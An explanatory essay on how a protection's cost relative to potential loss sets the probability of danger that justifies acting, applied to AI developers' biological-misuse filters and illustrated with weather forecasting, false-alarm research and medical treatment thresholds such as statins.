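# How cheap protection lowers the probability of danger that justifies acting

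## Deciding before the danger is established

A protective measure can be worth taking even when the danger is probably absent, if its burden is small compared with the harm it could prevent. Weather forecasters have a rule for such decisions, and so do doctors deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Developers of the most capable AI models now face the same kind of decision, because they must choose whether to treat a new model as dangerous before their tests have established whether it is.

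In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release its model Claude Opus 4. One worry was that the model might help a person with only basic technical training make a biological weapon. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests for this risk, so Anthropic reported that it "could not rule out the need" for stronger protections, though it had not shown that they were needed.

Anthropic switched the protections on anyway. They included a filter made up of classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. The filter checks what users type and what the model writes, and blocks a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected it to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions by mistake.

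More testing does not always clear up this kind of doubt. In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. The biology results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) point in different directions:

- On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that rarely gets written down, every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts. None beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
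- On open-ended questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.
- Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They saw substantial potential to help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

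A careful reader could conclude from those results either that the model was dangerous or that it was harmless. OpenAI treated it as dangerous, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was calling this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

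### Two actions and two states of the world

In a simplified version of the decision, the developer can turn the filter on or off. The model either can or cannot give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, and the developer does not choose which is true. The two actions and two possible states of the world give four possible outcomes.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
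|---|---|---|
| **Filter on** | The developer pays for the filter, and the filter prevents the harm | The developer pays for a filter that had nothing to prevent (false positive) |
| **Filter off** | Nothing stands between the capability and its misuse (false negative) | No cost and no harm |

A false positive here means designating a harmless model as dangerous, and a false negative means failing to designate a dangerous one. Engineers who build filters use "false positive" differently. Anthropic, for example, uses it to mean a legitimate question that the filter blocks. In the table, those blocked questions are among the filter's drawbacks, which fall on the developer and its users across the whole top row, whether or not the model is dangerous.

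The table also overstates the filter's value by counting all of the harm as prevented. A real filter prevents only some of it, so the top left cell should hold the cost of the filter plus the remaining harm.

A false positive is easier to undo than a false negative. When Anthropic switched on the protections for Claude Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model to be below the level of concern. A developer that makes a false positive pays for the filter for some months and can then turn it off. A false negative has no comparable remedy once somebody has used the model in an attack.

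To compare the two actions, the developer can work out the expected loss of each: multiply what each outcome costs by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. Suppose that the filter costs $5 million, counting the computing and the value of the legitimate work it blocks. Suppose also that a model with the capability and no filter would do $1 billion of harm on average, and that the developer puts the probability of the capability at 2%. (All three figures are invented.)

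- With the filter off, the expected loss is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million.
- With the filter on, it is $5 million, because the developer pays for the filter in either state and the filter prevents the harm.

The filter is the better choice by $15 million, even though the model is 98% likely to be harmless. If the probability of danger were only 0.2%, leaving the filter off would be better, because the expected loss would be $2 million, which is less than the filter costs.

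Acting and not acting are equally good at some probability between those two. This probability is the action threshold, written p*, above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. In the example it is 0.5%, the cost of the filter divided by the loss. In general, the cheaper a measure is relative to the harm it would avert, the lower the probability of danger that justifies taking it.

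A developer can therefore believe that its model is probably harmless and still be right to protect it, because the decision depends on what each error would cost as well as on that belief. A developer that waited until danger was more likely than not would be acting as though the filter cost half of the possible loss, which in the example would be $500 million instead of $5 million.

The loss has to include harm to everyone, since most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the developer. A company that counted only the damage to itself would calculate a smaller loss and therefore a higher action threshold.

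### Thresholds, safeguards and designations

AI developers usually write about their decisions in terms of capability thresholds rather than expected loss. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance by a developer or regulator, that calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model could do, such as the filter or restrictions on who may use the model. Another safeguard is protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that a thief cannot run a copy without the filter.

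Two company policies contain the best-known thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published in 2023 and updated to version 3.4 in July 2026, matches dangerous capabilities with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those it recommends to the whole industry. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

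Both policies are still changing. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has said that it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its framework too.

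The two companies describe the biological threshold in similar terms. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Neither definition includes a test score, so staff have to judge whether a model meets it from scores on other tests, such as virology questions.

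That judgement leads to a designation, a decision to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold, whether or not anyone has shown that it has. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the test results. Under the company's framework, the panel weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The company's leadership then makes the final decision on the safeguards. Outsiders can therefore learn from a designation what the developer has decided to do, but only indirectly how probable the developer thinks the danger is.

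A developer can designate a model for protection unless it has shown that the model lacks the dangerous capability (ruled it out), or only once it has shown that the model has the capability (ruled it in). If the developer has shown neither, the model is in the zone of ambiguity. The first policy then switches the filter on and the second leaves it off, although the evidence is the same.

Anthropic was following the first policy when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the lighter safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt about whether a model was far enough away was a reason to use the stronger safeguards.

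In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security measures because its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which is above "High". On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it.

Ruling out a dangerous capability is hard partly because a poor test score may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Ruling out also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

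The action threshold makes these two terms more exact. To justify leaving the filter off in the example above, the developer has to show that the probability of the capability is below 0.5%, or one in 200, but does not have to prove the model harmless. This is still a demanding standard, and the mixed results for ChatGPT agent would not come close to meeting it. Any probability above 0.5% justifies switching the filter on, even one far too low to rule the capability in.

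### Three quantities that the word "risk" runs together

A 2% risk from a model could mean a 2% probability that the model has the dangerous capability, or a 2% probability that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe. Confusing the two can reverse the decision about whether to act. People often also mix in a third quantity, the size of the harm.

Here, p always means the first of these, the probability that the model has the capability. The other two are part of the loss, L, which is the expected harm if the model has the capability and no safeguard is in place. L is the probability that somebody would then use the model to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. It should include only harm that the model adds, not harm from an attack that would have happened without it.

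OpenAI's framework similarly separates capability from harm. For each kind of danger, one column describes what the model can do and another describes the severe harm that could follow. In biology, the first column describes help to a novice, and the second describes more frequent attacks by non-state groups. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could remain well above the capability threshold for years without any such event, because few people want to carry out an attack and those who do still need materials and laboratory skill.

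Safeguards reduce the harm without changing p. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models, examined several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. All shared the same underlying model, but one had no biological safeguards and others had the full set that the public would get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable across the biology benchmarks and that every version with the full safeguards refused a task about evading screening. Tests on an unprotected version help estimate p, and a protected version's refusals help estimate how much of the loss the safeguards prevent.

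The invented figures illustrate the error of mixing up the quantities. Suppose the $1 billion loss comes from a 0.5% chance that someone uses a capable, unfiltered model in an attack that does $200 billion of damage. With p at 2%, the overall probability of such an attack is 2% of 0.5%, or 0.01% (one in 10,000).

The one in 10,000 probability of an attack should be compared with the break-even probability for the full $200 billion loss, which is $5 million divided by $200 billion, or one in 40,000. It is four times that, just as 2% is four times 0.5%, so the filter is still worth its price. Comparing it with the action threshold of one in 200 would make the danger seem far too remote to act on, but that threshold came from a loss that already allows for how unlikely an attack is, so the comparison would discount for it twice.

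A defender of the filter can make the opposite mistake by reading the 2% as the chance of an attack. Multiplying 2% by $200 billion gives an expected loss of $4 billion instead of $20 million, which would seem to justify safeguards 200 times as expensive as the evidence supports.

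## The cost-loss rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have been dividing the cost of protection by the loss for about a century, on behalf of people such as fruit growers who can heat an orchard against frost or councils that can salt their roads before ice forms. Forecasters make many predictions and soon learn whether each was right, so researchers have been able to study what happens to people who follow the rule, including whether they tire of taking precautions against weather that never comes.

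### Deriving the threshold

The standard version has one user, one kind of bad weather and one protective measure. In *Predictability and economic value*, written at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson supposes that the user can either pay C for protection or do nothing and lose L if the bad weather comes. The probability that it comes is p.

As with the AI filter, acting costs C whether or not the bad weather comes, and not acting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. The action threshold p* is this cost-loss ratio.

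This version again counts the whole loss as prevented. Suppose instead that orchard heaters save only a share e of the crop that frost would have killed. A grower who lights them pays C and still loses (1 − e)L if the frost comes, so acting costs C + p(1 − e)L on average, while not acting still costs pL. Acting is cheaper when C is less than peL, and the threshold becomes

p* = C/(eL).

Richardson reaches the same result for the general case, where the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

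A less effective measure has a higher threshold than a more effective one at the same price. Halving e doubles p*. If e is smaller than C/L, the threshold rises above 1, and the measure loses money even when bad weather is certain. For example, somebody who spends $100,000 to prevent 5% of a $1 million loss is $50,000 worse off when the bad weather comes.

The table gives the action threshold for a loss of $1 million as the cost of the measure falls.

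| Cost of acting | Measure prevents the whole loss | Measure prevents half | Measure prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 100% | Never worth taking |
| $100,000 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| $50,000 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| $4,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

A cheap measure can be worth taking at a lower probability of danger than an expensive one, even if it prevents less of the loss. If the potential loss is $1 million, a $4,000 measure that prevents a tenth of it is worth taking once the probability of danger reaches 4%, while a $100,000 measure that prevents all of it is not worth taking until the probability reaches 10%.

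The rule gives the lowest average expense over many decisions, provided that the forecast probabilities are reliable, meaning that rain falls on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance. A forecaster with a long record can usually correct a bias by relabelling the probabilities. If rain has fallen on 20% of the "10%" days, the user should read 10% as 20%.

The idea goes back to the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström, who wrote in 1922 about the effectiveness of weather warnings. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits Thompson and Brier with stating the rule in its modern form in 1955. Allan Murphy then connected the rule to the scores forecasters use to grade their work. In 1977 he showed that reliable probability forecasts are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts to users at every cost-loss ratio.

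Carter had already pointed out the weakness of forecasting only "rain" or "no rain". A forecaster who does this normally predicts rain when its probability passes 50%. That suits a user whose cost-loss ratio is 0.5, but the ratios researchers have found in practice are much lower. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

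### A forecast of snow that did not come

In December 2008, forecasters predicted three to five inches of overnight snow for central Pennsylvania. Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, a conference paper for the American Meteorological Society, describes the choice one institution there faced. If snow blocked its roads and car parks, it would have to close, at a cost of more than $1 million. Protecting against that would cost $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime.

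At the higher overtime figure, the cost-loss ratio was 0.004, so the institution should have paid for the overtime at any probability above 0.4%, or one in 250. Grumm, who worked for the US National Weather Service, put the chance of more than three inches at about 40%. That estimate was based on all the precipitation falling as snow. Some of it might have been rain, so the real probability was lower, but it would have had to be a hundred times lower than his estimate to change the decision. At 40%, doing nothing had an expected cost of at least $400,000.

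About one inch fell. The forecaster felt he had failed, but Grumm judged the forecast good for this user. Paying for 250 unnecessary nights of overtime would cost the institution as much as a single closure.

The ratio of 0.004 is correct only if the overtime would certainly have kept the institution open. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, e would be 0.5 and the threshold would double to 0.8%, still far below 40%.

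The Weather Service's categories are much less sensitive. It generally issues a winter storm watch when it considers the event about 50% likely, and a warning at about 80%. An institution that waited for the warning would act only when the probability was 200 times its own threshold. The Weather Service could not fix this by choosing a different level, because an airport, a school district and a ski resort have different costs and losses. Each needs to know the probability itself and its own ratio of cost to loss.

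### What a forecast is worth to different users

A user with a very low threshold may be better off ignoring the forecast and protecting every time. Richardson works out when this is true by comparing the user's average expense with and without a forecast.

The base rate, s, is the share of occasions on which the bad weather occurs. A user who knows only the base rate can protect every time, at a cost of C per occasion, or never, at an average cost of sL, and will choose the cheaper policy. A user with perfect forecasts would protect only when necessary, at an average cost of sC. The value of a real forecast, V, is the saving it brings over the cheaper of these two policies, divided by the saving that perfect forecasts would bring.

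The quality of a yes-or-no forecast comes down to two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad-weather occasions that the forecaster predicted. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless occasions on which the forecaster predicted bad weather anyway. With r for the cost-loss ratio C/L, the formula is

V = [min(r, s) − F(1 − s)r + Hs(1 − r) − s] / [min(r, s) − rs],

where min(r, s) is the smaller of r and s. A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast with a value of 0 is no better than the fixed policy, and a user who follows one with a negative value ends up worse off than with no forecast at all.

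The forecast's value is highest, at H − F, for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. For this user, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so even a modestly informative forecast helps. For users whose ratios are further from the base rate, one of these fixed policies is already good, so the forecast adds less.

Suppose that heavy snow falls on 10% of winter nights, and that a forecaster predicts 80% of those nights correctly and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. A user with a ratio of 0.1 gets 70% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. The Pennsylvania institution, with its ratio of 0.004, would do very badly by following the same forecaster:

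- It would pay for overtime on 17% of nights, which averages $680 a night.
- It would be caught out on 2% of nights, which averages $20,000 a night.
- Paying for overtime every night would cost only $4,000 a night.

An institution in that position should protect all winter. Even a probability forecast would help it only by sometimes showing that the chance of snow was below 0.4%, since any higher figure leads to the same action. (A test of an AI model is equally useless to the decision about a filter if no result could bring p below p*.)

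Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. The forecasts were made five days ahead and covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 about 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts benefited everyone more and helped a much wider range of users, because each user could act at a different threshold. For rain above 20 millimetres, which fell about 2% of the time, nearly all of the benefit went to users with low ratios.

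### Users who cannot afford a bad run

Not everyone aims for the lowest average expense. Carter describes an operator with little capital who mainly wants to avoid a run of losses, and who should therefore protect more often than the rule recommends. Richardson makes the same point using utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the user. If losing $1 million is more than 250 times as bad as losing $4,000, the user should pay the $4,000 for protection even at a probability below C/L.

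Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated how much difference this makes. In his example, a damaging event, such as a hard freeze, strikes on one day in 30 on average. The event costs an unprotected user 1 unit, and protection costs 0.1 units a day. The forecasting system's skill is fixed, but the user can choose how readily to act on its forecasts. Acting more readily raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

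The average loss over a 30-day month is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. A user who worries about the worst month in a hundred should accept a rate of 0.23, nearly three times as high. Stephenson's formulas also give the price of this caution:

| | Lowest average loss | Smallest worst-in-100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Share of damaging days caught | 47% | 75% |
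| Days of protection per month | About 3 | About 7 |
| Average monthly loss | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Never protecting would cost 1 unit a month on average, so the cautious user saves almost nothing on average and is paying to avoid disastrous months. Protecting every day would remove the uncertainty, but it would cost 3 units every month, three times the average cost of never protecting. Fear of large losses is a reason for a lower threshold, but in this example it justifies constant protection only if the user is extremely averse to risk.

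Stephenson also shows that, for a forecast to beat never acting, on average, the number of alarms per damaging event must be below H/r. With a hit rate of 47% and a ratio of 0.1, the limit is 4.7. With the same hit rate and the snow example's ratio of 0.004, it is more than 100. However, hit rates usually fall as events become rarer, which lowers the limit.

### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

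Protective action taken at a low probability of bad weather usually turns out to be unnecessary. When the chance is 10%, it is unnecessary nine times in ten. The main criticism of low thresholds is that people will learn to ignore warnings that are usually false alarms.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, begin with Aesop's fable. Responding to a warning costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry "wolf" whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

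Roulston and Smith therefore add a compliance rate, q, the probability that people act when they receive a warning. The forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of the event passes a threshold, w. Lowering w causes more false alarms, which reduces q.

In the simplest version of the model, q equals w. If forecasters warn at 10%, only 10% of people respond, and if they warn at 60%, 60% do. Forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The average expense, as a fraction of L, is then

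1/2 − w(1 − w²)/2.

The 1/2 is the loss if nobody ever responded, and the rest is the loss people avoid by responding. A forecaster who lowers the warning threshold w covers more of the dangerous occasions but persuades fewer people to respond on each one. The avoided loss is greatest when w is 1/√3, or about 58%, even though the cost-loss ratio is close to zero. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, far above the threshold that the cost-loss rule alone would give, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify this.

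Raising the threshold limits the damage from mistrust, but even at the best threshold, people in this model avoid only 38% of the loss that full compliance would prevent.

The 58% depends heavily on the assumption that q equals w. Roulston and Smith also tried a relationship in which people tolerate false alarms fairly well. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, compliance is about 40% if forecasters warn at 1% and about 79% if they warn at 30%. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average expense by more than half. But when people respond only to near-certain warnings and such warnings are rare, changing the threshold saves less than 5%.

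In the model, therefore, a forecaster can have good reason to set the warning threshold far above C/L. How far depends on how people respond to warnings. Roulston and Smith had no measurements of this response and called the relationship poorly understood.

#### Experiments

The clearest evidence that false alarms change behaviour comes from a laboratory experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). Participants played someone responsible for a town's roads. In each of a series of trials, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt the roads or risk ice. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

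LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, a statistically significant but moderate effect. An effect of that size is hard to reconcile with the version of Roulston and Smith's model in which nine in ten people ignore a warning issued at a 10% probability. LeClerc and Joslyn also found that lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance, but telling people the probability of freezing did.

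*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study built on a cost-loss game, supports giving people probabilities. Players were more likely to take the action a siren would call for when they saw the event's probability than when they got a flat recommendation. The flat recommendation suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because it sounded certain and then turned out wrong. Giving players both kept most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the risk had informed the recommendation, without giving the numbers, helped little.

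These experiments isolate the effect of false alarms better than any field study can, but nobody in them was in danger.

#### Tornado warnings

In the United States, no tornado follows about three in four tornado warnings. This share, called the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used casualty records from 1986 onwards to show that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after allowing for tornado strength, local tornado frequency and warning time. The study could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, so it is an inference that false alarms increased casualties by making people less likely to respond.

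Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and compared what each person had done with the false alarm ratio of their county. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take any protective action. In the statistical model, the odds of doing so were about 18% lower when the ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

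This is hard to explain as a simple loss of trust, because in the same interviews, people's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false. Something else about these counties could account for the difference, and only 11% of the sampled households responded. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

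A later, larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, conducted in 2016. The county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what the fable suggests. On average, participants thought 39% of warnings in their area were false.

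This is not conclusive evidence for low thresholds. The average false alarm ratio in the participants' counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. Few lived where warnings were usually right, so the surveys could not easily detect how a low false alarm ratio affects compliance. They also relied on people's memories of what they had done, sometimes long afterwards.

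Overall, the evidence favours a real but modest cry-wolf effect, though its size outdoors is very uncertain. The effect can still be severe in particular places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that during repeated false evacuation alarms in the town of Carnation, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

American forecasters have acted as though the effect matters. By 2017 they were applying a higher threshold to tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Missed tornadoes, like false alarms, may also lower trust in the Weather Service and make people less inclined to respond to later warnings, according to work by Ripberger and others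 that Lim and colleagues cite.

### Warnings that others must obey and measures the decider carries out

The objection from false alarms applies when one person decides that the danger justifies acting and someone else has to act. A tornado forecaster, for example, cannot make a family take shelter. The Pennsylvania institution could pay its own staff to work overnight, so it did not need the public to believe the forecast. In Roulston and Smith's model, q is 1 under full compliance, regardless of past false alarms, and the best threshold is again C/L.

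An AI developer that switches on a filter is in much the same position as the institution. The classifiers check every request, and they work just as well if the developer's last three designations were false positives. Raising the threshold to preserve people's trust in warnings would therefore be a mistake for this kind of safeguard. Anthropic's recommendations to the rest of the industry are more like tornado warnings, because other companies choose whether to follow them.

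In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues applied the cost-loss method to volcanoes, including Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimated that a forecasting system could have cut the losses there by about 90%, despite raising 40 false alarms for one eruption. The estimate assumes that the authorities would have acted promptly on every alarm. The false alarms would have been fairly cheap because the response was to close the summit and its trails temporarily. Authorities can order a closure without persuading each hiker that an eruption is likely, but hikers still have to respect it. Ardid and colleagues therefore support more cautious thresholds only if the extra alerts do not reduce compliance and trust.

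A company's safeguard can also depend on people who grow tired of alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that engineers often set industrial alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity to avoid missing anything. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators start to respond more slowly or not at all. An AI developer would face this problem if its filter only flagged suspicious conversations for staff to review, but would largely avoid it if the filter blocked those conversations automatically.

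The people who pay for a measure may lose patience too. Grumm notes that budget managers would want to save the $3,000 to $4,000 whenever they could. After several nights of overtime and no snow, they could easily conclude that the policy was wasteful, even though they should expect a long run of unnecessary nights with a threshold of one in 250.

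## The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know what is wrong with the patient. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for calculating the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating a patient is better than not treating. In simple cases the rule matches the forecasters' cost-loss rule, but it also covers treatments that harm a sick patient more, or less, than a healthy one.

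### Benefit to the sick and harm to the healthy

Suppose that a doctor suspects pneumonia, has no further test to order, and must decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. The table gives the days of healthy life that the patient loses in each case. (The figures are invented.)

| | The patient has pneumonia | The patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Antibiotics** | 25 days | 2 days |
| **No antibiotics** | 100 days | 0 days |

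The 25 days are 20 days of illness that the antibiotics fail to prevent plus 5 days of side effects, which are worse in someone who is already weak.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer reduced these four outcomes to two differences. The net benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, here 100 − 25 = 75 days. The net harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves a patient who does not, here 2 days.

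If p is the probability of disease, treatment gains pB on average from the chance that the patient is ill, and loses (1 − p)H from the chance that the patient is not. The doctor should treat when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two are equal at

p* = H/(H + B) = 1/(1 + B/H).

In the example the threshold is 2/77, or 2.6%. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is 10% likely should prescribe, because on average the patient gains 7.5 days from the possible benefit and loses 1.8 from the possible harm, a net gain of 5.7 days. If the treatment had the same net benefit but took 25 days from a healthy patient, the threshold would be 25%, and the doctor should not prescribe it.

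The threshold depends only on the ratio of the benefit (B) to the harm (H). It is 50% when they are equal, 10% when the benefit is nine times the harm and 1% when it is 99 times the harm. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter for the US Institute of Medicine, suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be below 10%, because they are safe and work well. It also describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians said they would start such a patient on anti-clotting drugs if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%.

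### The same rule in two forms

In the cost-loss rule, somebody who takes an unnecessary precaution loses C, so H = C. Somebody who takes a necessary one pays C instead of losing L, so B = L − C. Putting these into the medical formula gives

p* = C/(C + L − C) = C/L.

If the measure prevents only a share e of the loss, B is eL − C and the threshold becomes C/(eL), as it did for the orchard heaters.

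B is the net benefit to a sick patient, so C must be subtracted from the loss L that treatment prevents. Using all of L for B by mistake would give a threshold of C/(C + L) instead of C/L. The error hardly matters when C is 1% of L, because the threshold comes out as 0.99% instead of 1%. But when C equals L, the mistake gives a threshold of 50%, although the measure could only break even if the danger were certain.

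The medical form is more general because it counts the losses from treatment separately for sick and healthy patients. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi write in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 article, that Pauker and Kassirer assumed a sick patient loses as much from treatment as a healthy one. Pauker and Kassirer's formula does not need that assumption. In the pneumonia example, a sick patient loses 5 days to the antibiotics and a healthy one loses 2. If both had lost 2 days, B would have been 78 and the threshold 2.5%.

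The cost of an AI filter may also depend on whether the model is dangerous. A model with advanced biological skill is probably more useful to legitimate researchers, so blocking their questions would lose more value. In the earlier example, the filter costs $5 million and the loss is $1 billion. If the filter instead costs $20 million when the model has the dangerous capability, B is $980 million, H is still $5 million, and the threshold rises only from 0.50% to 0.51%. When the loss is far larger than either cost, the threshold depends almost entirely on what the safeguard costs if the model is harmless.

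### Statins and the fall in their price

Statins, which lower cholesterol, show how a treatment threshold can change when protection becomes cheap. Doctors in England use a calculator called QRISK to estimate a person's ten-year risk of developing cardiovascular disease (chiefly heart attacks and strokes) from smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises them on how high this risk should be before they offer a statin to someone who does not yet have the disease.

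In July 2014 NICE lowered this level from 20% to 10%. Mark Baker, its director of clinical practice, said in the announcement, *Taking further steps to tackle the risk from heart attacks and strokes* (2014), that the drugs' effectiveness is now well proven "and their cost has fallen".

Pfizer had lost its patent on atorvastatin, which it sold as Lipitor, and other companies had begun to sell much cheaper versions. A year's supply of high-dose atorvastatin cost £368 in a 2008 economic model and £35 by 2014, according to NICE's full guideline, *Lipid modification* (2014). PMLive quoted NICE as saying that it was updating its guideline partly "to reflect changes in the price and availability of generic statins".

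If the price had been the only cost of treatment, and 20% had been exactly the break-even point, that fall in price would have lowered the threshold to about 2%. NICE lowered it only to 10%, although its own modelling found that moderately strong statins were cost-effective compared with no treatment at every realistic level of risk. For a 60-year-old man with a 10% risk, NICE estimated that a standard dose of atorvastatin cost £4,125 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, compared with no treatment. A QALY is the equivalent of one year in full health, and the guideline counted treatments as cost-effective at up to £20,000 per QALY.

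The committee had reasons for caution unrelated to price. Side effects might be more common in ordinary practice than in clinical trials, the size of the benefit was uncertain, and the QRISK calculator was imperfect. The committee also considered offering statins to everybody above a certain age, but decided that any age limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

Price was only part of the reason the old threshold was 20%. An economic model from 2005, when statins cost an average of £317 a year, found them cost-effective at a 10% risk for people aged 65 or under. The model discounted future costs heavily and future health only lightly, which made the drugs look more cost-effective. Still, it suggests that NICE's threshold was already above the economic break-even point for many patients before the price fell.

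#### The 2023 update

NICE reviewed the evidence again in 2023 and still found that statins were cost-effective below a 10% risk. In its new guideline, *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), NICE kept 10% as the level at which doctors should offer a statin. But it told them not to rule one out below 10% if the patient had an informed preference for it or if the calculator might be underestimating the risk.

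The committee agreed that more people taking statins would mean fewer heart attacks and strokes. It kept the 10% threshold because many people at higher risk were still untreated. Only about 60% of those with a risk of 20% or more were on cholesterol-lowering treatment. Persuading more higher-risk people to accept treatment would do more good than offering it to people with less to gain.

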